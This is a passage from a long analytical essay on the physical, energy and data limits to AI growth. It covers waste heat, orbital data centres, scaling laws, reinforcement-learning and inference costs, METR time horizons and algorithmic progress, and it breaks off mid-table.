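The resources within reach are also finite. The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent from Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The philosopher Toby Ord put that distance at about 16.5 billion light years in a 2021 paper on the edges of the universe. In 2004 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power at the pace of Moore's law, roughly once every year or two, for more than about 600 years. Their result assumes that the expansion will keep accelerating, as present measurements suggest.

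### Waste heat on Earth

On Earth, the heat that computers give off would become a serious problem well before AI could use all the available sunlight.

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and loses heat by radiating it into space. When people release additional heat, the planet warms until it radiates that much more. Doubling carbon dioxide traps nearly 4 extra watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect this to cause about 3 °C of warming in the long run, or roughly 0.8 °C per watt per square metre. Extra heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight, or 1.2 × 10^15 W, would therefore warm the Earth by about 2 °C.

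Fission power stations release about three joules of heat for every joule of electricity, and fusion plants that drive steam turbines would release a similar amount. All of this heat adds to what the Earth's surface already receives. If AI used only such plants and doubled its power use every year, it would add 2 °C of warming in about 14 years, eight years before its electricity use matched the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

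A solar panel adds less heat because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight. It still adds some if it is darker than the surface it covers. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light and turns 20% into electricity. On desert sand that reflects 35%, the panel absorbs an extra 25% of the light, so it adds 1.25 joules of heat per joule of electricity. On darker ground that reflects 20%, it adds only half a joule.

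*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that if the present exponential growth of computing continues, heat will be a greater obstacle in the coming decades than data or money. It calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect heat already flowing through the Earth. This is close to true for solar panels on dark ground, but it overlooks that panels covering bright desert absorb sunlight the sand would have reflected.

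However, Zhu and Zhu oppose slowing AI down because they think it could prevent more heat than it produces. For example, working out the best routes for over 40,000 large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours, they estimate, while poor routes burn tens of thousands of extra tonnes of fuel. The heat saved could easily exceed the heat from the calculation. But the savings are limited by the fuel that ships now waste, whereas exponential growth in computing has no such limit. The paper also gives no figure for the heat the Earth can safely take, so readers can't work out from it when growth would have to stop.

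### The 6.5-year countdown

The sequel does give a date. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, claim that the Earth will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years, in three steps:

1. The Earth is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, which they treat as the point where ecosystems begin to collapse irreversibly.
2. Warming the Earth by one degree takes 4.76 × 10^23 joules, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10^23 joules.
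3. The Earth gains 1.36 watts per square metre more than it loses, or 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year. Dividing the second figure by the third gives 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is right, but none of it involves AI. Zhu and Zhu say that the countdown describes a world without AI's influence, that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor", and that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance. At 30 GW, AI releases about 9.5 × 10^17 joules a year, or 1/23,000 of the Earth's heat gain.

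They also suggest that unrestrained AI growth might shorten the countdown to four or five years. To produce enough heat for that, AI would have to use an average of about 200 to 430 TW over the whole period, or 10 to 20 times humanity's current energy use. Even if AI's power use doubled every year from 30 GW, its heat would take about 17 years to add up to 1.42 × 10^23 joules, assuming that none of it escaped into space.

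The countdown is also doubtful as climate science. It implies warming of 0.3 °C in 6.5 years, or 0.46 °C per decade, while the recent pace has been 0.2 to 0.3 °C per decade. The 1.5 °C mark is a political target. The risk of irreversible damage rises with temperature, but scientists have not found a single threshold at 1.5 °C where the global ecosystem collapses.

AI's carbon emissions are a more immediate concern than its heat. The heat from a gas-fired power station soon escapes into space, but its carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries.

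### Data centres in orbit

In *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, Dolgonosov (2026) also expects growing energy use to overheat the atmosphere eventually, even without carbon emissions, and suggests moving energy-intensive production off the planet. His model can't estimate when the move will become necessary, because it combines heat with shortages of money, labour and materials in a single coefficient.

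In January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites into orbit. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX calling the system a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the whole energy output of its star. The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

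The full system would generate 120 GW, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). That is four times the power needed to run all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, or only two doublings. It is also about three ten-quadrillionths of the Sun's output, so the system would be a very small step towards Kardashev II.

#### Cooling in a vacuum

Space is cold, but a satellite has no air or water to carry its heat away, so it has to radiate the heat as infrared light. A perfectly black surface at absolute temperature *T* radiates *σT*⁴ watts per square metre, where *σ* is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^−8. At 300 K this comes to 459 watts. A flat panel that radiates from both sides therefore gets rid of 918 watts per square metre, and the area needed for 1 GW is

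10^9 W / 918 W/m² ≈ 1.1 million m²

or 1.1 square kilometres. A real radiator needs more, because it isn't perfectly black and also absorbs some heat from the Sun and the Earth. A hotter one needs less. At 350 K, the area falls to about 0.6 square kilometres.

Computers in orbit would need less area for radiators than for solar panels. Panels that turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover about 2.9 square kilometres to generate 1 GW. Radiator area alone therefore doesn't support the argument in Zhu and Zhu's second paper that cooling by radiation, together with the energy needed for launches, rules out orbital computing on a useful scale.

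SpaceX's first design, the AI1 satellite, has up to 110 square metres of radiators, according to Tom's Hardware. A million satellites generating 120 GW would produce 120 kW each. If the panels radiate from both sides, they could shed this heat at about 40 °C. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives a peak of up to 250 kW. At that level, the radiators would have to run at over 100 °C, or the peaks would have to be short, with time to cool down between them.

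The AI1 design is physically possible, but it requires much better performance than existing equipment delivers. Tom's Hardware reports that the International Space Station uses 422 square metres of radiators to remove about 70 kW of heat, at a cost of up to $500 million. AI1 would have to remove over six times as much heat per square metre, at a small fraction of the cost.

#### Launches and sunlight

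SpaceX expects its Starship rocket to carry millions of tons a year into orbit, according to its reply to critics of the application, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The application gives the example of launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, each tonne supplying 100 kW of computing power, which would add 100 GW annually. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, this would take 27 launches a day. The growth would be linear rather than exponential, and at that rate orbital computing would take 35 years to match today's world electricity supply.

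Launch heat is a smaller problem. In their first paper, Zhu and Zhu point out that an orbital data centre must keep more heat off the Earth than its launch releases. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which releases about 5 × 10^13 joules. One hundred tonnes of satellites using 100 kW per tonne would release that much heat in about two months.

The case for computing in orbit also depends on steady sunlight. In SpaceX's sample layout of 998,240 satellites, about half are in sun-synchronous orbits, which can stay in nearly constant sunlight. The rest are in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, where they can spend up to about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. Those satellites would need batteries or have to compute less while in shadow.

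The Los Angeles Times reports that Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, partly because of the risk of collisions and debris. SpaceX replied that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 km up. This is a weak answer on its own, because the satellites cross one another's paths at several kilometres a second. Safety depends more on how reliably they can steer and on what happens when one fails. Amazon also has an interest in the outcome, because it is building a rival satellite network.

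#### How far along the projects are

No company has an orbital data centre on this scale. In its application, SpaceX predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI "within a few years", Scientific American reports. But it warned investors that its plans rely on "unproven technologies" and might never be commercially viable, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) notes that US law requires such warnings and that they help protect a company from lawsuits. The warning is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail, but it does confirm that nobody has yet shown the system can pay for itself.

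SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, says that the company's growth strategy depends on making Starship work at scale. The rocket is not yet dependable. The Los Angeles Times describes a flight in which mechanical arms caught the returning ship in mid-air, a day after its booster had exploded.

SpaceX told investors that it aimed to fly its first demonstrations in late 2027, according to Quartz (2026), while its filing gave 2028 as the earliest date for deployment. Szondy reports that the company asked the FCC to waive the usual deployment deadlines, and that the regulator's deadline for the first satellite is 25 November 2033.

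Google, the start-up Starcloud and Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin also have orbital computing projects. Google plans to launch two test satellites for its Project Suncatcher by early 2027, according to The Next Web. They can test whether AI chips survive radiation and exchange data in orbit, but not whether thousands of launches a year would be affordable.

### Robots that build robots

Capturing the Sun's whole output would take far more material than rockets could lift from the Earth. A shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance has an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. Collectors weighing only 1 kg per square metre would have a total mass of 2.8 × 10^23 kg, or about 85% of Mercury's mass. Launching them at a million tonnes a year would take 280 trillion years. Machines would have to mine the material in space and build most of the other machines.

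Forethought describes a chip production feedback loop, in which AI and robots build more chips, which run more AI. Its researchers expect a wider "industrial explosion" to begin when AI directs human workers. They guess that better guidance could double each worker's output, better management could triple a firm's, and people moving from office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. This gain happens only once, because people can work only so efficiently.

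Further growth would need robots that can do every job involved in making more robots. The researchers used data on American factories to estimate how long the first doubling would take. In 2022 these factories produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output could become new factories, the stock would double in about two years. The researchers thought that plentiful AI labour could shorten this to a year or less. They also estimated how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another, and again got about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

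The factory calculation leaves out a lot. The $2.6 trillion includes food, medicines and cars, and a food factory can't simply switch to making machine tools. The $5.4 trillion excludes the mines, power stations and ports that factories depend on. Industries also grow at different speeds, and the slowest necessary one limits the rest. A leading chip factory takes years to build and depends on specialised machines from a few suppliers. Robots might speed up this work, but we can't tell by how much from the average return on factory equipment.

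The researchers expect the number of robots to double faster as experience accumulates. Across many industries, costs fall by half after production has doubled a certain number of times, so they assumed that the growth rate of robots would double after every one to five doublings of their number. They extended this trend until robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which gave a final doubling time of a few days in the cautious case and less than a second in the aggressive one. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the trend must stop holding at some point, and the cautious case relies on the same extrapolation.

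They thought a doubling time of days or weeks was a more plausible upper bound on speed, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Animals show that complex machines can copy themselves quickly from common elements. But flies and rats eat food that other living things have made, while an industry making computers would have to refine silicon and build power stations. The comparison is better evidence that fast copying is physically possible than that such an industry could achieve it.

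Material shortages might also slow the growth in the number of robots. The researchers think this unlikely, since past economies found substitutes or better ways to mine. They also accept that people might choose not to automate everything, or might regulate automation.

How long AI's power use would take to reach the Sun's whole output depends much more on its doubling time than on its starting point. Growing from 30 GW to that level would require about 54 doublings. That would take about 54 years at one doubling a year, about 320 years at one every six years (the recent pace for robots), and about 1,250 years at 3% annual growth (typical of the world economy).

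## What each increase in computing buys

More energy and chips mean more compute, but not necessarily much more capability. The effect of added compute is best understood for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers describe this effect with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow.

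### Loss and its floor

During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on the token that does come next is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that token. If the model gave the token a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69. At 10% the loss is 2.30, and at 100% it is 0. A scaling law predicts the average loss over a large amount of text.

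Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*a* + *B* / *D*^*b*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

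*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Even an ideal predictor can't know which name will follow "My sister is called". A predictor that always had to guess among about 5.4 equally likely tokens would have a loss of 1.69. The rest of the loss, which more compute can remove, is called the reducible loss.

Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP. For the best result on a given budget, *N* and *D* have to grow so that the second and third terms shrink by the same factor. Halving the second term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7 times as many parameters. Halving the third takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9 times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the product, so

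compute needed to halve the reducible loss = 7.7 × 11.9 ≈ 91 times as much

Halving it again takes another 91-fold increase in training compute, or about 8,300-fold in total. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, each halving takes 2.8 years. If spending stopped growing and only chips improved, at 1.49-fold a year, each halving would take 11 years.

### What later fits changed

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, repeated the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their best fit had a loss floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 91.

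They traced the difference to two mistakes. The original team's fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, so it stopped before it reached the best values. The team then made the fit worse by rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. The original paper also claimed a precision that would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

The paper's practical advice, to use about 20 tokens per parameter, survived. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust.

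The height of the floor is less certain. Chinchilla's reducible loss, its height above the floor, was about 0.25 under the original fit and about 0.16 under the new one. Nobody has trained a model near the floor, so its height is an extrapolation that depends on the kind of formula used. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one full set of training runs, both formulas explain over 99% of the variation in loss. On a sparser selection from the same runs, the old formula explains 95.4% and the *Skaling* formula 99.5%. Formulas that give such similar results within the range of the data can still give different predictions for another thousandfold increase in computing.

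### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on capability

Much of the floor comes from choices that don't matter. A model can't reliably predict whether a writer will use "big" or "large", and this adds to its loss, but either word will do when the model itself is writing. *E* therefore measures how unpredictable writers are, not the rate at which a model must fail at tasks.

Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a text with a large number followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts the factors has to find them, and no known method can do that for large numbers on ordinary computers. Human text therefore doesn't limit a perfect predictor to human ability, contrary to what *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* suggests. It remains unclear whether training can produce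 such a predictor.

Small gains in accuracy also add up over a long task. Suppose a task has many steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*, so the length that a model completes half the time is

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
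| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% makes the task a model can complete ten times as long, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. As *p* approaches 100%, *H* grows without limit.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. A model that catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes can manage tasks about ten times as long. But if one step in 1,000 depends on something the model cannot find out, its limit is 693 steps, however much compute went into it.

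### An experiment on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how far models can get when each step is easy. Each model had a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model only had to keep going without a mistake, because the task required no outside knowledge or planning.

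The first experiment gave the models one word per turn and did not let them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time. With a constant success rate of 99% per step, accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step.

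The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy fell as they went along. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When the record contained no errors, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the further accuracy dropped. Letting the model reason before each answer fixed this, at least in the Qwen3 models they tested, but making the model larger did not.

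They also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered directly managed no more than six. Of the models that reasoned first, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,940. Their success rates per step differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long.

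Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where a model has many possible actions and may follow any of several good plans. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their test is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real tasks. The experiment is good evidence that tests of short tasks can hide progress, but weaker evidence of how much computing that progress requires.

A rough calculation suggests that larger pre-training runs can't explain most of the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If mistakes per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling task length would take 91 times the compute, or 2.8 years if compute grew fivefold each year. METR's time horizon, which measures task length, has doubled about every four months. Either mistakes fall much faster than loss does, or most of the gain has come from something other than larger pre-training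 runs.

### How much text is left

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In a 2022 version, they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. The newer estimate is higher partly because carefully filtered web pages proved to be good training material, and partly because models can benefit from training on the same text several times.

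At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 54 times the compute used for Grok 4 in 2025. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that size in early 2028. Training with ten times as much compute requires only about 3.2 times as many tokens.

Running out of text would not stop progress all at once. In the Chinchilla formula, 300 trillion tokens reduce the third term to 0.036, about a fifth of its value for Chinchilla. In the 2024 refit, the term falls to 0.011, about a seventh of the refit's value for Chinchilla. More text could then lower the loss only slightly, although both figures extrapolate the formula to 600 times the largest amount of data in the original experiments.

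Text written by models can add to the supply of training data, but training on it without checking its quality is risky. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model learns only from the output of the one before, rare patterns disappear and the text eventually turns to nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that year that the damage stays limited if developers keep the original human text and add the new text to it.

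### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, a program or a person judges the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Since late 2024 developers have used RL to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This gave developers two new ways to use compute: more RL during training and more reasoning during inference.

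In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning (RL) and inference both need large increases in computing to improve capability. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils. A hundredfold increase in inference computing raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL computing raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take a 10,000-fold increase.

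Ord compared this with pre-training, which grew about 100-fold between successive GPT models up to GPT-4. Other researchers had estimated that a 100-fold increase in training has roughly the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Since RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, he estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take a millionfold increase in RL.

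| Gain | Pre-training | Inference | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score from 20% to 80% | not estimated | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| One GPT generation | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

One reason RL yields so little improvement for the computing it uses is that a model learns little from each attempt. In pre-training, a model learns from every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

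At first, developers used so little RL that scaling it up added little to the total compute used for training. Increasing RL from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pre-training raises the total by about 9%. But once RL matches pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by about 9. A chart from xAI, the developer of Grok 4, suggested that xAI had reached this point in July 2025. Ord calculates that another millionfold increase would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five whole data centres and then using five years of the world's electricity.

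That would leave inference as the main way to turn compute into capability. Developers pay for training once, but for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord's companion essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that the growth of pre-training has already stalled.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL works largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, and that extra inference often improves performance more than extra RL. But it disputes how long the high costs last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold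 a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score in mathematics, reasoning and software has fallen fast. They add that many record scores came from models that cost more to run, so a chart of record scores overstates what a dollar buys.

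At Epoch AI's rate, the price of a capability that takes 100 times as much inference as an older one falls to the older one's original price in two to three years. This helps people who can wait, but a developer that wants the next gain immediately still has to pay the full price.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. In a separate study, one RL method gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale. Ord's ratio reasonably describes OpenAI's early reasoning models, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it still holds.

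Rising costs also don't necessarily mean poor returns. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a model may use more compute because it thinks longer about the same task or because it is doing a bigger one, just as a person costs more for a week than for an hour. In another post, Redwood estimates that on the longest tasks leading models can complete successfully half the time, they cost about 3% of what a human would, and that this share has not risen.

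The returns look worse when a model has to improve something people have already improved. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that human work costs about $2,500 for each further 1% speedup, though it called this figure very uncertain. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real improvement. METR then estimated the budget at which a human and the AI would achieve equal improvement, which ranged from $0 to $3,300. Above that break-even budget, the human would achieve more for the same money.

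Ord's most pessimistic suggestion is that developers may no longer be able to turn compute into intelligence, only into longer thinking. One test of this is to stop a model from writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the task length at which Astra then succeeds half the time as between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier forecast from the same project, using data up to April 2026, was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but it suggests that models are also getting better at thinking without extra time.

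### Altman's logarithm

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant mainly training compute, data and inference compute. He added that one can apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains.

On this view, intelligence has no ceiling, but each equal gain multiplies the computing required, just as each equal increase in height multiplies the brick needed for a tapering tower.

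The scaling laws support only part of his claim. They predict loss over many orders of magnitude of compute, but loss is not intelligence, which has no agreed unit. They also predict shrinking gains. With the Chinchilla exponents, a tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and the next removes 30% of what is left. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase would bring the same gain. Over two or three orders of magnitude, that curve is hard to tell apart from the one the scaling laws predict.

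Altman expected investment to continue anyway, for two reasons. He estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and he claimed that the social and economic value of each step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially". His argument depends mostly on the second claim, because a step that costs ten times as much as the one before has to be worth about ten times as much to justify the spending. The essay gives no measurements to support this claim, and Altman runs a company that depends on investors believing it.

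### Time horizons and the top of the scale

METR estimates a time horizon by giving a model many tasks that people have also done against the clock. It fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, then reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results:

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
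|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is much less certain than it looks. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a gap equal to 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. To place the 50% point accurately, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended.

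METR had enlarged its set of tasks only a month earlier. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set, and most results stayed within their earlier ranges. In November it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The Information reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

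A model that completes long tasks half the time may be reliable enough for an employer only on much shorter ones. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, a model that completes 40-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete tasks of about 13 hours 80% of the time, and tasks of 35 minutes 99% of the time.

Naam calculates far shorter time horizons from the companies' own work. At 80% success, he gets about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap is because METR times people with general skill, while an expert who knows the job may need only a tenth as long. The rest is probably because real work is untidy. Neither set of figures shows a ceiling, but Naam's are the better guide to what a company can hand over to AI today.

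The new METR tasks also suggest where RL may stop producing gains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can check a proof or a piece of code thousands of times a day, but it can't easily check whether a research idea is worthwhile, so RL has less feedback to learn from.

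### Tests with a maximum score

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

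A full score isn't evidence that ability is unbounded, because a model that can barely solve all 43 problems gets the same score as one that could solve problems a thousand times harder. Scores that level off near the top aren't evidence of a ceiling either. Suppose each equal step in a model's ability multiplies its odds of solving a problem by 19. Its score would go from 5% to 50%, then to 95%, then to 99.7%. The last gain in score is small, even though ability rose as much as it did in each earlier step.

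Time horizons have no maximum score in principle, because a task can always be longer. In practice, a person has to do the task first, or at least estimate how long it would take. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 5.6 doublings from a 40-hour week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 to 4 months, METR will need year-long tasks by the second half of 2028, and it would have to start timing people on them in 2027.

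## Better algorithms and AI that improves AI

Larger pre-training runs probably explain only a small part of the recent growth in time horizons. Much of the rest comes from better methods, which are the best argument for growth without limit because they need no new material. A developer who halves the compute needed for training gains as much as one who doubles the number of chips, but uses no extra silicon, power or land.

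Even so, the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability can't keep falling forever. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 fell by two-thirds every year, after 56 years a developer could train an equal model with less than one FLOP. The trend has to stop well before that. Developers could still use the compute they save to train more capable models, so a minimum for one level of capability doesn't show where capability would stop.

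### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress by measuring how much AI has improved, subtracting the part that extra compute explains, and crediting the rest to better methods. The estimate therefore includes the effect of anything the calculation leaves out, such as better data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The best-known estimate is threefold, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They gathered over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and calculated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same accuracy. Their figure covers only pre-training. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated progress across all stages of training at 3.5-fold a year, and in 2026 Ho estimated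 it at tenfold. These newer figures are less certain because the compute used for models since 2024 is uncertain.

Another estimate uses a fixed target, GPT-2's loss. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match it 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with and without each invention and found much smaller gains than Ho's figures implied. Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.

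| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training at small scale | 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |
| Pre-training at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Training time to match GPT-2 | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Pre-training, from past test results | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 1 year |

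The gap between small and large scale matters for the claim that software can grow without new material. If the best methods pay off mainly in enormous training runs, progress in software depends on having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability *C* depends on the quality of algorithms *A* and training compute *T*:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

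If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising *A* to a million changes nothing until the developer gets more compute.

They also give a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because they expected more compute every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

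### When AI does the research

So far people have directed most of this work. If AI did it instead, each improvement in software would also make the AI better at finding the next one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought modelled this feedback loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their main quantity, *r*, is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

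Let *S* be software quality, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, and let *X* be all the research effort so far. If both start at 1, the definition of *r* gives *S* = *X*^*r*. When AI does all the research on those chips, twice the software quality means twice the research per day, so *X* grows by *S* in each unit of time. Its proportional growth rate is *S*/*X*, and *S* grows *r* times as fast:

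growth rate of *S* = *r* × *S*/*X* = *r* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

Each doubling of *S* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/*r*). Better software speeds up research, but research also slows as the easiest improvements run out. If *r* is above 1, the first effect is larger, so the growth rate rises.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for 40 doublings, as a multiple of the first |
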